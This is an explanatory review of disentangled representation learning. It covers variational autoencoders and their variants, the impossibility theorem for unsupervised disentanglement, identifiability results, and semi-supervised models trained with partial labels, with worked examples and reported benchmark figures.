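# Weakly supervised disentanglement: learning interpretable latent factors from partial labels, comparisons and grouped data

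## Latent factors and why unlabelled data do not fix them

Disentangled representation learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to describe complicated data by a small set of separate, understandable properties. A photograph of a face is stored as many thousands of pixel values, none of which means much alone. Most of the difference between one face photograph and another comes from a few properties, called factors of variation, such as who the person is, which way the head points and where the light comes from. A model that compresses the photograph produces an internal code, or representation, which is disentangled if each factor has its own coordinate or block of coordinates. If only the head turns, for example, only the coordinates for head direction should change.

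*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) lists the benefits people expect from such a code. It should let a learner learn new tasks from fewer labelled examples, discard a nuisance such as lighting, and answer questions such as "how would this face look from the left?". By 2019, researchers had applied disentanglement methods to abstract reasoning and curiosity-driven exploration, according to Google AI's *Evaluating the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019).

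Labelling every photograph with its identity, pose and lighting would make the problem easy, but it would be expensive. Weak supervision uses less information, such as a few labelled images, judgments that one face resembles a second more than a third, or pairs of photographs known to show the same person. The case for using even this much supervision rests on a negative result about learning from images alone with a kind of model called the variational autoencoder.

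### The variational autoencoder and its relatives

Suppose each photograph is generated in two steps. First, a vector z of factor values is sampled, with one number each for identity, pose and light (identity really needs several). Then a fixed process, the scene and the camera, turns z into an image x. The learner observes only x and must infer something like z from it.

A variational autoencoder (VAE), which Diederik Kingma and Max Welling introduced, consists of two neural networks. The encoder takes an image and outputs, for each coordinate of the code, a mean and a variance. These coordinates are the latent variables. Together the means and variances define a normal distribution over codes, written q(z|x). The decoder takes a code drawn from that distribution and produces a distribution over images, p(x|z). The designer also fixes a prior p(z), a distribution that codes should follow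 before anyone has seen an image, and almost always chooses independent standard normal variables. Training then maximises the evidence lower bound (ELBO), averaged over the images:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] \;-\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The left-hand term measures reconstruction: how probable the original pixels of a face are when the model encodes the face, draws a code and decodes it. This term is low if the code has lost the direction of the light. The right-hand term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution lies from another and is zero when they are the same. It penalises the encoder for storing information in the code. For a single latent variable with mean μ and variance σ², the penalty is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²). An encoder that outputs mean 0 and variance 1 for every face has no penalty, but its code carries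 no information about the face. Encoding a pose of 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1 adds a penalty of about 2.9, which is worthwhile only if the reconstruction term improves by more than that. The whole expression is called the evidence lower bound because it never exceeds the log-probability that the model gives to the image, known as the evidence. After training, researchers usually drop the variances and use the means as the representation.

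The β-VAE, from Irina Higgins and colleagues, multiplies the KL penalty by a number β greater than 1. With β = 4, the penalty for the pose report above rises from 2.9 to 11.7. The encoder must therefore convey less information about its input and keep its distribution closer to the prior, whose coordinates are independent. The hope is that the independent coordinates will match the factors.

What exactly does the extra charge penalise? Averaged over the data, the KL term splits into three parts. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, set the split out as follows:

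$$\underbrace{I(x;z)}_{\text{mutual information}} + \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big)}_{\text{total correlation}} + \underbrace{\sum_j D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_j)\,\|\,p(z_j)\big)}_{\text{coordinate by coordinate}}$$

Here q(z) is the distribution of codes over the whole data set. The mutual information measures how much the code reveals about the image. The total correlation is zero exactly when the latent variables are independent across the data set. The remaining term only pushes each variable towards the bell-shaped distribution set by the prior. A β-VAE penalises all three terms more heavily, including the information that a good code needs, so its reconstructions are usually blurry.

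Two later variants, the FactorVAE and the β-TCVAE, put the extra weight only on the total correlation. The FactorVAE estimates it by training a classifier to tell real codes from codes whose coordinates have been shuffled between images, while the β-TCVAE computes a biased estimate from each small batch. The AnnealedVAE instead penalises the gap between the KL term and a target C, which rises slowly from zero. The expectation was that a tightly limited code would first capture the factor that helps reconstruction most, then others as C rose. The two versions of the DIP-VAE push the covariance matrix of the codes towards the identity matrix. Version I uses the encoder's means, and version II uses the randomly sampled codes. All six methods, counting the β-VAE, assume that independence across the data set will bring out the factors.

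### Test images and scores

Researchers need to know the true factors to score a code for disentanglement, so they test on image collections for which they chose the factor values and photographed or rendered the combinations. Five of these collections recur throughout this literature.

| Image set | What it shows | Factors, with the number of values |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites | A white shape on black | Shape (3), size (6), orientation (40), horizontal position (32), vertical position (32) |
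| Shapes3D | A rendered object in a room | Floor colour (10), wall colour (10), object colour (10), size (8), shape (4), viewing angle (15) |
| Cars3D | Rendered cars | Car model (183), viewing angle around the car (24), camera elevation (4) |
| SmallNORB | Photographs of toys | Toy category (5), camera elevation (9), viewing angle (18), lighting (6) |
| MPI3D | A robot arm holding an object | Object colour (6), shape (6) and size (2), camera height (3), background colour (3), two arm angles (40 each) |

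Locatello and colleagues added three harder versions of dSprites, one with randomly coloured shapes, one with a noisy background, and one with patches of Munch's *The Scream* behind the shape. Unlike a collection of face photographs, these datasets have few factors, and each varies independently of the rest.

Later comparisons rely mostly on two scores. The mutual information gap (MIG) finds the two latent variables that carry the most information about each factor, subtracts the smaller amount from the larger, and divides by the factor's entropy (its total uncertainty). It then averages the results over factors. DCI disentanglement, from Cian Eastwood and Christopher Williams, instead scores each latent variable by whether it is important for predicting one factor or several. It trains a predictor of each factor from the code and records how important each latent variable is for each prediction.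 It then uses entropy to measure how widely each variable's importance is spread over the factors, and averages over variables, giving more weight to those that matter more.

The table illustrates the arithmetic with an invented code for faces that has four latent variables. Each entry in the upper rows is the mutual information between a latent variable and a factor, divided by the factor's entropy. For simplicity, the DCI calculation uses the same numbers as importances.

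| | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | Gap between top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Pose | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Light | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| One minus entropy of the column | 0.54 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| Share of total importance | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.25 | |

The MIG is the mean of the last column, (0.8 + 0 + 0.4)/3 = 0.40. The DCI score is the weighted mean of the fourth row, 0.81. The code does poorly on MIG and well on DCI because pose occupies two variables. That duplication lowers the MIG, whereas only v1, which mixes identity with light, lowers the DCI score.

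Disentanglement scores can disagree in practice. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) shows two models trained on Shapes3D that look about equally disentangled when each latent variable is varied in turn. One has a MIG of 0.66 and a DCI score of 0.77, while the other has a MIG of 0.33 and a DCI score of 0.94, so the two metrics rank the models in opposite orders. A reported gain on a single score therefore deserves some caution.

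### Two factors, rotated by 45 degrees

Hold identity fixed and let two factors vary: pose z₁ and light z₂, each an independent standard normal variable. Zero stands for a head facing the camera, or a lamp straight ahead. A decoder g turns the pair into a photograph. Now define two new variables by turning the axes through 45 degrees:

$$\hat z_1 = \frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad \hat z_2 = \frac{z_2-z_1}{\sqrt 2}$$

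Each is normal with mean 0 and variance ½ + ½ = 1. Their covariance is half the variance of z₂ minus half the variance of z₁, which is zero, and jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent. The new pair therefore has the same distribution as the old one. Geometrically, the density of two independent standard normals depends only on the distance from the origin, which a rotation does not change.

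Next build a second decoder, which undoes the rotation and then applies g:

$$\hat g(\hat z_1,\hat z_2) = g\!\left(\frac{\hat z_1-\hat z_2}{\sqrt 2},\; \frac{\hat z_1+\hat z_2}{\sqrt 2}\right)$$

The rotated model produces the same photographs with the same probabilities. A head turned by one unit under average light has the code (1, 0) in the original model and (0.71, −0.71) in the rotated one. Raising ẑ₁ by one unit turns the head and moves the lamp by 0.71 units each. Each new variable carries equal information about pose and light, so the MIG and the DCI score both drop to zero.

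Collecting more photographs cannot distinguish the two models, because both models assign the same probability to every possible photograph. A 45-degree rotation mixes the factors most thoroughly, but every other angle also gives a model that fits equally well.

### The impossibility theorem

The problem also arises without the bell curve's symmetry, as Locatello and colleagues showed in a theorem presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2019. For any two or more independent factors z whose joint distribution has a density, there is an infinite family of one-to-one functions f such that f(z) has the same distribution as z, but every coordinate of f(z) depends on every coordinate of z almost everywhere.

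The proof reduces the general case to the rotation, in four steps:

1. Pass each factor through its own cumulative distribution function, which turns it into a uniform variable between 0 and 1.
2. Pass each uniform variable through the inverse of the normal distribution function, which makes it standard normal.
3. Multiply the resulting vector by an orthogonal matrix with no zero entries. The vector remains standard normal, and every coordinate now mixes all the factors. A simple formula with one free parameter supplies infinitely many such matrices.
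4. Undo step 2 and then step 1, so that each coordinate regains its original distribution.

Suppose a method trained only on images finds a code that is perfectly disentangled with respect to z. A second generative model, with latent variables f(z), produces the same distribution of images, so the method would return the same code if that model had generated the data. That code is completely entangled with respect to f(z). The two models cannot be distinguished from images alone, so the method must fail for one of them.

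The problem was already known in independent component analysis (ICA), the study of how to recover independent source signals from mixtures. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that nonlinear mixtures do not determine their sources, although linear mixtures of non-Gaussian sources do. Locatello and colleagues add an explicit construction of a completely entangled alternative that fits the data equally well. Their proof covers priors with independent coordinates, and they expect a similar result for other priors.

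The theorem allows the decoder to be any function. Real photographs come from a much narrower class of processes, and a method whose inductive biases (built-in preferences among solutions) happened to match that class could succeed. Locatello and colleagues conclude that inductive biases are necessary in the model, to pick out one solution, and in the data, so that the solution is the right one. Whether the six existing methods had suitable biases had to be tested experimentally.

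### Twelve thousand models without labels

Locatello and colleagues trained 12,600 models, one for each combination of the six methods, six regularisation strengths (the value of β, or its counterpart), 50 random seeds and seven image sets. They fixed the strengths in advance, measured each model with six disentanglement scores, and estimated that the computation would take about two and a half years on one graphics processor. The random seed sets the network's starting weights and the other chance elements of training. Every model had the same convolutional architecture and ten latent variables, and trained for 300,000 steps.

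As regularisation grew stronger, the total correlation of codes sampled from the encoder's distribution generally fell, which is what the methods' objectives reward. But the total correlation of the encoder's means, which people use as the representation, generally rose. Only DIP-VAE-I, which constrains the means directly, kept it low throughout.

The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores, averaged over metrics and image sets. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. The method's share varied widely; for the MIG, it was 11% on the noisy version of dSprites and 71% on SmallNORB. Even so, no method won consistently, and a lucky seed with a poor regularisation strength often beat an unlucky seed with a good one.

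This randomness would matter less if a user could train fifty models and pick the best without labels. Locatello and colleagues checked whether reconstruction error, the KL term, the ELBO or total correlation tracked the disentanglement scores, and found no clear pattern. They also found no rule of thumb about regularisation strength that held across the image sets.

They also tried tuning on an image set with known factors and reusing the setting on a new one. In 10,000 trials, they compared a model chosen this way with a randomly chosen one and counted how often the chosen model did at least as well. When the score and image set stayed the same and only the random seed changed, it did so 80.7% of the time, but this requires labels for those images. The rate fell to 59.3% on a different image set, and to 54.9%, barely better than chance, when the score also differed. The 2020 version of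 the study, which added MPI3D and covered more than 14,000 models, found 52.7% for that last comparison.

Locatello and colleagues also tested whether disentangled codes reduce the number of labels needed for later tasks. They divided the accuracy of a factor predictor trained on 100 examples by its accuracy after training on 10,000. Models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have a higher ratio. They concede that this negative result is the weakest of the set, because the models seldom disentangled the factors well. They also acknowledge that all the experiments used mostly synthetic images, one network architecture and independent factors. Real collections of faces are messier, so they seem unlikely to make selection without labels easier. Later studies examined how few labels are enough to choose among trained models.

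### Identifiability from the decoder alone

Learning without labels might still work if the class of decoders is restricted until no rotated alternative fits the data. The goal is identifiability, which means that all models that fit the observed distribution recover the same factors, up to relabelling and rescaling. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) separates two senses of the term. A model is statistically identifiable if every successful training run yields the same code up to a simple transformation. It is structurally identifiable if that code also matches the factors that produced the data. Statistical identifiability is the weaker property, since a hundred runs could all learn the same mixture of pose and light.

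Nelson and colleagues show that if a decoder stretches or shrinks small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, and different runs agree on the network's final output, then the runs' codes agree up to a rotation, a reflection and a shift, within an error proportional to √(2L + L²). This bound is zero at L = 0, but cutting L from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces it only about threefold.

The remaining rotation is the same ambiguity that made pose and light inseparable in the earlier example. Nelson and colleagues remove it by running linear ICA on the finished code to find the rotation that makes the coordinates least Gaussian. This fails for two Gaussian factors, because the coordinates are equally Gaussian under every rotation. To recover the true factors, they must therefore assume that the factors are independent and non-Gaussian, that the real image-forming process also nearly preserves distances,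 and that the autoencoder reconstructs perfectly. A white square sliding across a black image meets the distance condition, because equal steps change equal numbers of pixels wherever the square is. If the square can also grow, the distortion is no longer constant but stays bounded.

In experiments by Nelson and colleagues, a plain autoencoder, which has no prior and no KL penalty, did surprisingly well when combined with ICA. They measured modularity, the degree to which each latent variable encodes only one factor. Averaged over four image datasets, the autoencoder with ICA scored 0.65, the β-VAE 0.59, and the same autoencoder without ICA 0.39. On MPI3D, the β-TCVAE did better than the autoencoder with ICA, at 0.51 against 0.44. The experiments followed an established protocol that uses the labels to choose hyperparameters, so these are best-case figures, and the selection problem raised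 in 2019 remains.

A small change to one latent variable changes every pixel a little, and one column of the decoder's Jacobian matrix gives the pattern of these changes. Simon and colleagues require the columns for different factors to be orthogonal at every point. For faces, the pattern from turning the head and the pattern from moving the lamp would have an inner product of zero. They call this functional orthogonality and regard it as part of what makes concepts separate.

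Let J₁ and J₂ be the orthogonal columns of pose and light. The rotated decoder has columns (J₁ + J₂)/√2 and (J₂ − J₁)/√2, whose inner product is ½(‖J₂‖² − ‖J₁‖²). This is zero only where pose and light alter the image with equal strength. The orthogonality requirement therefore rules out the rotated model unless the strengths are equal everywhere, in which case orthogonality alone cannot distinguish the rotated model from the original.

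Simon and colleagues prove that the factors can be recovered, up to their order and a rescaling of each one, under either of two sets of assumptions. Both sets include additional smoothness conditions. The first requires the factors to be independent and at most one of them to be Gaussian, which excludes the example of two normal factors. The second does not require independence, but the factors must have a bounded range in which every combination of values can occur. Hair length and gender may then be correlated, provided that every hair length occurs with every gender.

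This result relies on a strong assumption about the decoder and the data, which is what the 2019 theorem says is needed. It is therefore better described as consistent with the impossibility claim than as a challenge to it, which is how it was presented. Photographs may not satisfy the assumption. Turning a head and moving a lamp both change the pixels around the nose, and the two changes need not cancel.

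To test the theory, Simon and colleagues trained 720 normalizing flows, invertible networks that compute exact probabilities, on artificial data with three, six or nine factors. All fitted the data equally well. Those trained with a penalty for non-orthogonal columns recovered the true factors much more accurately, often almost perfectly, and did about as well with dependent factors as with independent ones. Because the data were built to satisfy the theory's assumption, the experiment confirms the mathematics but provides little evidence about photographs.

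The VAE's encoder helps to explain why β-VAEs sometimes disentangle factors. It outputs a separate variance for each latent variable and no covariances. If the variance is lower for pose than for light, rotating the code by 45 degrees would create a covariance that the encoder cannot represent. The usual encoder therefore favours particular axes, and earlier work had shown that this pushes the decoder towards orthogonal columns. Simon and colleagues tested the encoder's role by replacing its distribution with a more flexible one and leaving the rest of the β-VAE unchanged. Over ten seeds, average DCI disentanglement fell from 0.53 to 0.18 on Shapes3D and from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites. Scores still varied widely across seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.30 for the ordinary β-VAE on Shapes3D.

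Galperin and Köthe (2026) work with real face photographs in *From Core to Detail*. Their entropy-ordered flows add a penalty to the usual training loss of a normalizing flow. The penalty is the sum of the logarithms of the Jacobian's column lengths, minus the logarithm of the volume that the columns span. A box with edges of given lengths has the greatest volume when the edges are perpendicular, so the penalty is zero exactly when the columns are orthogonal. Computing every column would take too long for images, so they estimate the sum from one randomly chosen column per image, and training takes two and a half times as long as usual. Afterwards they rank the latent variables by entropy, which measures how strongly the image varies along each one.

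Galperin and Köthe make weaker assumptions than Simon and colleagues and prove less. Their model encourages orthogonality with weight λ but does not enforce it, and its prior is standard normal, which the theorem for independent factors excludes. They aim only for statistical identifiability, because nobody knows the true factors of a photograph. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits, they counted the latent directions that were sufficiently aligned between two runs with different seeds. With λ = 1 there were about 121 after 300 passes through the data and 154 after 500. Carefully tuned VAEs reproduced at most 16, and ordinary flows reproduced none. Some of the features are easy to name, such as head pose, which alters the whole image, and eye gaze, which alters a few pixels.

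Where the factors are known, the flow has a smaller advantage. On Shapes3D, the flow with λ = 1 had a higher DCI score than the β-TCVAE (0.52 against 0.42) but a lower MIG (0.15 against 0.31). On dSprites, the same setting scored 0.14 on MIG and 0.07 on DCI, well below the β-TCVAE's 0.26 and 0.25. Weakening the penalty to λ = 0.1 raised the flow's dSprites scores to 0.26 and 0.19, but on CelebA it cut the number of reproducible features from 121 to 25. On this evidence, agreement between seeds, which can be measured without labels, is a poor guide to the scores that require them.

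The method also assumes that the data form one connected family. To cover separate clusters, such as the ten digits in a set of handwritten numerals, an invertible network must sharply distort its smooth coordinates, which the orthogonality penalty discourages. Galperin and Köthe therefore do not claim to disentangle such data globally, and they describe CelebA, which has only one class of object, as a largely benign case.

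## Semi-supervised autoencoders with labels for some factors

People can identify handwritten digits at a glance, so labels for digit identity are easy to collect. Kingma, Rezende and colleagues (2014) gave the digit its own latent variable in *Semi-supervised Learning with Deep Generative Models*. They trained a VAE on a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones, which is called semi-supervised learning.

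The M2 model splits the code into two variables. The labelled variable y takes one of ten values, one per digit. The free variable z is a vector of standard normal variables that captures the remaining variation, such as slant and stroke width. To generate an image, the model draws y and z independently and passes both to the decoder p(x|y,z). The encoder has two parts: a classifier q(y|x), which gives each digit a probability, and a network q(z|x,y), which takes the image and a digit and outputs the means and variances of z. Slant and stroke width are not labelled, and the design does not give them separate coordinates within z.

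### An objective for labelled and unlabelled images

For a labelled image, y is an observation just as the pixels are, and the ELBO changes little:

$$\log p(x,y) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x,y)}[\log p(x|y,z)] + \log p(y) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z|x,y)\,\|\,p(z)\big) \;=\; B(x,y)$$

For an unlabelled image, the digit is one more latent variable, and p(x) is the sum of p(x,y) over the ten digits. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(y|x) turns the sum into an average. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so

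$$\log p(x) \;\ge\; \sum_y q(y|x)\log\frac{p(x,y)}{q(y|x)} \;\ge\; \sum_y q(y|x)\,B(x,y) + H\big(q(y|x)\big) \;=\; U(x)$$

where H is the entropy of the classifier's output.

Suppose a handwritten digit could be a 4 or a 9, with B = −100 for the 4 and −103 for the 9. A classifier that gives each a probability of one half has U = −101.5 + 0.69 = −100.81, where 0.69 is the entropy. U is highest, at −99.95, when the classifier gives the 4 a probability of 0.95. Training on unlabelled images therefore moves the classifier towards the digit that fits the image better, while the entropy term keeps it from becoming more certain than the difference in fit justifies.

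If the objective were just the sum of B over the labelled images and U over the unlabelled ones, the labelled images would train every part of the model except the classifier q(y|x). B(x,y) contains the decoder, the priors and the style network but not q(y|x), because it uses the true label instead of the classifier's output. *Semi-supervised Sequential Generative Models* (Teng, Le and colleagues, 2020) makes the same criticism of this sum.

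Kingma and colleagues close the gap by adding an ordinary classification loss, α times the average of log q(y|x) over the labelled images. They set α to a tenth of the number of data points, so with 100 labels among 50,000 images, each labelled image's classification term has a weight of 50. They note that the loss also follows from the variational derivation if the class probabilities are unknown and have a Dirichlet prior. U requires B for every class, so the computation needed for training grows in proportion to the number of classes.

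### Digit error rates with 100 to 3,000 labels

Kingma and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits, keeping the labels for only a small, balanced subset of the 50,000 training images. They also tried two variants. M1 trains an ordinary VAE on all the images and then feeds its codes to a separate classifier, a transductive support vector machine. M1+M2 trains M2 on M1's codes instead of on pixels. The table gives the percentage of test digits misclassified by each method and by a convolutional network trained only on the labelled images.

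| Labelled images | Share of training set | Convolutional network | M1 with classifier | M2 | M1+M2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2% | 22.98 | 11.82 | 11.97 | 3.33 |
| 600 | 1.2% | 7.68 | 5.72 | 4.94 | 2.59 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 6.45 | 4.24 | 3.60 | 2.40 |
| 3,000 | 6% | 3.35 | 3.49 | 3.92 | 2.18 |

With ten labels per digit, the stacked model reached an error rate of 3.33%, compared with 0.96% with every label. The split into y and z explains only part of this result, since M2 alone did about as well as M1, which has no labelled variable. At 3,000 labels, M2 was slightly worse than the convolutional network. On SVHN, a set of house numbers cropped from street photographs, the stacked model misclassified 36% of digits with 1,000 labels.

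The evidence that M2 separates digit from style is visual. Kingma and colleagues encoded a test image and decoded the same z with each of the ten values of y, which gave ten different digits in what looks like the same handwriting.

### Partially specified models

A model of face images needs more than one named variable. Identity is categorical and light direction is continuous, and an encoder may infer one more easily once it has the other. *Learning Disentangled Representations with Semi-Supervised Deep Generative Models* (Siddharth, Paige et al., 2017) extended M2 to such cases with "partially specified models", in which the modeller names the variables of interest, states their types and the dependencies among them, and leaves everything else to neural networks. Naming a variable does not fix its meaning, however, and an earlier workshop paper, *Inducing Interpretable Representations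 with Variational Autoencoders* (Siddharth, Paige et al., 2016), had noted that without some labels nothing guarantees that y holds the digit and z the style.

With N unlabelled and M labelled examples, the objective is

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} U(x^n) + \gamma \sum_{m=1}^{M}\left\{ \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x^m,y^m)}\!\left[\log \frac{p(x^m,y^m,z)}{q(z|x^m,y^m)}\right] + \alpha \log q(y^m|x^m)\right\}$$

The expectation is the earlier B in different notation. The new weight γ controls how much the labelled examples count overall, whereas α controls only the classification loss. Siddharth and colleagues express γ through the supervision rate ρ = γM/(N + γM). With 100 labels and 50,000 unlabelled images, γ = 1 gives a rate of 0.2%, and a rate of 50% requires γ = 500.

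M2's encoder infers y and then z given y, so the network outputs q(z|x,y) directly. Suppose instead that the encoder infers the light z from a face photograph and then the identity y given the light. The networks now supply q(z|x) and q(y|x,z). The objective needs q(z|x,y), the distribution of the light given the photograph and the known identity, and computing it would take an integral over every possible light. The estimator avoids the integral in five steps:

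1. Replace q(z|x,y) inside the logarithm with q(y,z|x)/q(y|x). The labelled term becomes the expectation of log p(x,y,z)/q(y,z|x), plus (1 + α) log q(y|x). Every density inside the expectation is now a product of network outputs.
2. Draw S values of the light, z¹ to zˢ, from q(z|x), which does not use the label.
3. Give each draw the weight w = q(y|x,z), the probability that the encoder assigns to the true identity under that light. Since q(z|x,y) is proportional to q(z|x) q(y|x,z), these weights correct for sampling from the wrong distribution, a technique called importance sampling.
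4. Divide the weights by their mean, Z, because the constant of proportionality is unknown. This is the self-normalisation. Average the log-ratios from step 1 with the normalised weights.
5. Estimate log q(y|x) by the mean of log w, which by Jensen's inequality is a lower bound on average.

The full estimator for one labelled example is

$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\left\{ \frac{w^s}{Z}\log\frac{p(x,y,z^s)}{q(y,z^s|x)} + (1+\alpha)\log w^s \right\}$$

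In an invented example, three draws have weights 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and log-ratios −200, −202 and −206. The mean weight is 0.6, so the normalised weights are 1.5, 1 and 0.5, and the weighted average is −201.7, compared with −202.7 without weights. The mean of log w is −0.61. With α = 10, the classification part contributes 11 × (−0.61) = −6.7, for a total of −208.3. If the identity prediction does not depend on the light, all the normalised weights equal 1 and the estimator reduces to the objective of Kingma and colleagues.

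In the referee reports that NIPS (2017) published, one referee doubted that the added generality was worth much and saw no reason why the 2014 model could not handle a continuous labelled variable if a continuous distribution replaced the classifier. That argument seems right for continuous labels, but it does not cover an encoder that infers z before y.

### Digits, house numbers, faces and counting

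On MNIST, with the same structure as M2, Siddharth and colleagues obtained error rates of 9.71% with 100 labels, 3.84% with 600, 2.88% with 1,000 and 1.57% with 3,000. These rates are lower than M2's, but the paper describes the two models as on a par, and the standard deviations are close to one percentage point. The stacked M1+M2 model had lower error rates with up to 1,000 labels. All three referees criticised the MNIST results as weaker than those from 2014, but the published figures are weaker only than the stacked model's.

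With 1,000 labels among 70,000 SVHN images, the 2017 version had an error of 38.9%, compared with 36.0% for M1+M2. With 3,000 labels, its error fell to 29.1%. The 2016 workshop version, which passed the classifier's probabilities straight to the decoder instead of sampling a digit, had a lower error on SVHN (30.3% with 1,000 labels) but a higher error on MNIST (12.2% with 100 labels). The SVHN error differs by more than eight points between two versions of the same method, which makes small differences between methods hard to interpret.

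Varying γ showed that raising the supervision rate above the natural share of labels helps when labels are very scarce. Raising it too far makes the model overfit the few labelled images, and the test error rises again.

The face experiment used the Yale B photographs of 38 people under different lighting, with six labelled images of each person (228 in all) and a supervision rate of one half. With full labels, the identity error was 1.9% and the lighting error was 3.1%. With six labelled images per person, the identity error was 3.5%, but the lighting error was 17.6%. Siddharth and colleagues' baseline, an earlier method, had an identity error of about 30% and a lighting error of about 10%. Its identity score comes from a nearest-neighbour match on estimated skin reflectance rather than direct classification among the 38 people, and one referee suspected that the baseline was a straw man.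 Partial labels worked well for identity, a categorical factor, but poorly for lighting, a continuous factor on which the baseline did better.

The last experiment used 82,000 images, each containing one to three MNIST digits, shifted and scaled. The model must infer how many digits there are, so the number of latent variables varies. The results table is headed "Count Error", but the figures are described as accuracies in the caption and rise with more labels. When the model only had to arrange given digit images, it counted correctly in 85.5% of cases with a tenth of the images labelled, 93.3% with half and 99.8% with all. When a pretrained MNIST model also had to generate the digits, the figures were 76.3%, 80.3% and 84.8%. Supervision was fairly strong, since a label also included the separate digit images, which amounts to drawing a box around each digit.

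### When the free variable carries the label

Almost all of these numbers measure how well the encoder predicts a label. The classifier can be perfect even if the decoder ignores y, because the α term trains the classifier without involving the decoder. The free variable z comes from the same image and can encode the digit as well as the style. If it does and the decoder ignores y, changing y from 4 to 9 still produces a 4. The KL penalty discourages this only weakly, because encoding one of ten equally likely digits in z adds only about log 10 = 2.3 nats per image, which is small compared with the reconstruction term for 784 pixels.

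Cheung, Livezey and colleagues (2014), in *Discovering Hidden Factors of Variation in Deep Networks*, observed this leakage in a plain autoencoder for faces with seven outputs for expression and 793 free units. Changing the expression label left the generated face unchanged, because information about the expression had spread over hundreds of free units. They therefore penalised the squared covariance, within each training batch, between every label output and every free unit. With the penalty, the decoder could change the expression of people absent from the training set and leave their other features largely intact. The penalty was unnecessary when z had fewer than ten units, but training was then far more difficult to converge. Because covariance measures only linear relations, a free unit can still carry information about the label without penalty if its spread, but not its mean, differs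 between smiling and neutral faces.

Adversarial training can catch such cases. Mathieu, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Disentangling factors of variation in deep representations using adversarial training*, replaced the discrete y with a vector s that a network computes from an image, so that the model can also handle classes it has never seen. Training relies on swaps:

- The decoder must reconstruct image A from its own z and the s of another image of the same class.
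- The decoder also combines the z of image A with the s of an image B from a different class. No correct answer exists for this combination, so a discriminator network judges whether the result looks like a real member of B's class.

If z carried A's identity and the decoder relied on it, the swapped image would show the wrong identity and the discriminator would reject it. After training, a small neural network was used to try to predict the label from each part of the code.

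| Images | Predicted label | Error from z | Error from s | Error of random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game characters (Sprites) | Character attributes | 59.8% | 5.2% | 60.7% |
| Toys (NORB) | Toy category | 79.9% | 13.5% | 80.0% |
| Faces (Extended Yale B) | Person | 96.4% | 0.08% | 96.4% |

As intended, one small network could barely predict the label from the free part, although this does not prove that the free part contains no label information. The method requires knowing, for every training image, which others share its class.

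Klys, Snell and Zemel (2018), in *Learning Latent Subspaces in Variational Autoencoders*, also penalise label information in z. An auxiliary network learns to predict the labels from z, and the encoder learns to make those predictions as uncertain as possible. The model gives each binary label its own two-dimensional subspace, because a one-dimensional label can record whether a face wears glasses but not which glasses. The prior puts faces with and without the attribute in different regions of that subspace.

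They then changed an attribute in each image and used a separate classifier to check whether the change had worked. For glasses, an ordinary conditional VAE succeeded 96.0% of the time and the subspace model 99.6%. The rates were 88.9% and 97.8% for facial hair, and 63.0% and 76.2% for seven facial expressions. A third model, with the adversarial penalty but no subspaces, scored about one percentage point below the conditional VAE on all three tests, so the gain seems to come from the subspaces, at least on this measure. The model needs a label for every training image. For the expression data, Klys and colleagues produced most of the labels with a classifier trained on about 4,000 labelled faces, and discarded images on which its confidence was below 0.9.

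Nie, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *An Improved Semi-Supervised VAE for Learning Disentangled Representations*, changed the decoder's input instead. They started from a method that has labels for all factors at once and penalises the encoder for wrong predictions, then added a second reconstruction of each labelled image in which the true label replaces the inferred one. The decoder therefore learns directly what each value of y should look like. With 1% to 2.5% of images labelled, the change raised the MIG on dSprites, Shapes3D and a set of rendered robot-arm scenes. For dSprites, 1% is more than 7,000 images.

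Nie and colleagues found that enlarging z from 5 to 50 units on dSprites improved the disentanglement scores, contrary to the experience of Cheung and colleagues. They concluded that a large z does not cause leakage in their model. They inferred this from the scores and, unlike Mathieu and colleagues, did not try to predict the labels from z.

Even when z is independent of the label, its coordinates can have different meanings for different classes. For example, a coordinate might increase when one person's head turns left and when another person's head turns right. If both turns are equally common, the coordinate contains no information about identity, and the decoder can use y to undo the reversal and reconstruct every image perfectly. But transferring a pose from one person to the other turns the head the wrong way. Szabó, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Challenges in Disentangling Independent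 Factors of Variation*, call this the reference ambiguity and show that it is inherent in learning from weak labels. The discriminator of Mathieu and colleagues would not detect it, because the swapped image is still a plausible picture of the right person. Later work proved more generally that labelling one factor does not fully separate it from the others.

### Text classification without the free variable

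Decoders for text usually predict each word from the words before it, so they can write plausible sentences without using any latent variable. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Variational Autoencoder for Semi-supervised Text Classification*, found that the semi-supervised VAE fails on text with a standard recurrent decoder. If the decoder ignores y, B differs between classes only through log p(y), and training on unlabelled texts pushes the classifier to output the prior p(y) for every text, because that maximises U. When Xu and colleagues fed the label into the decoder at every word, the model beat purely supervised classifiers on film reviews and news articles.

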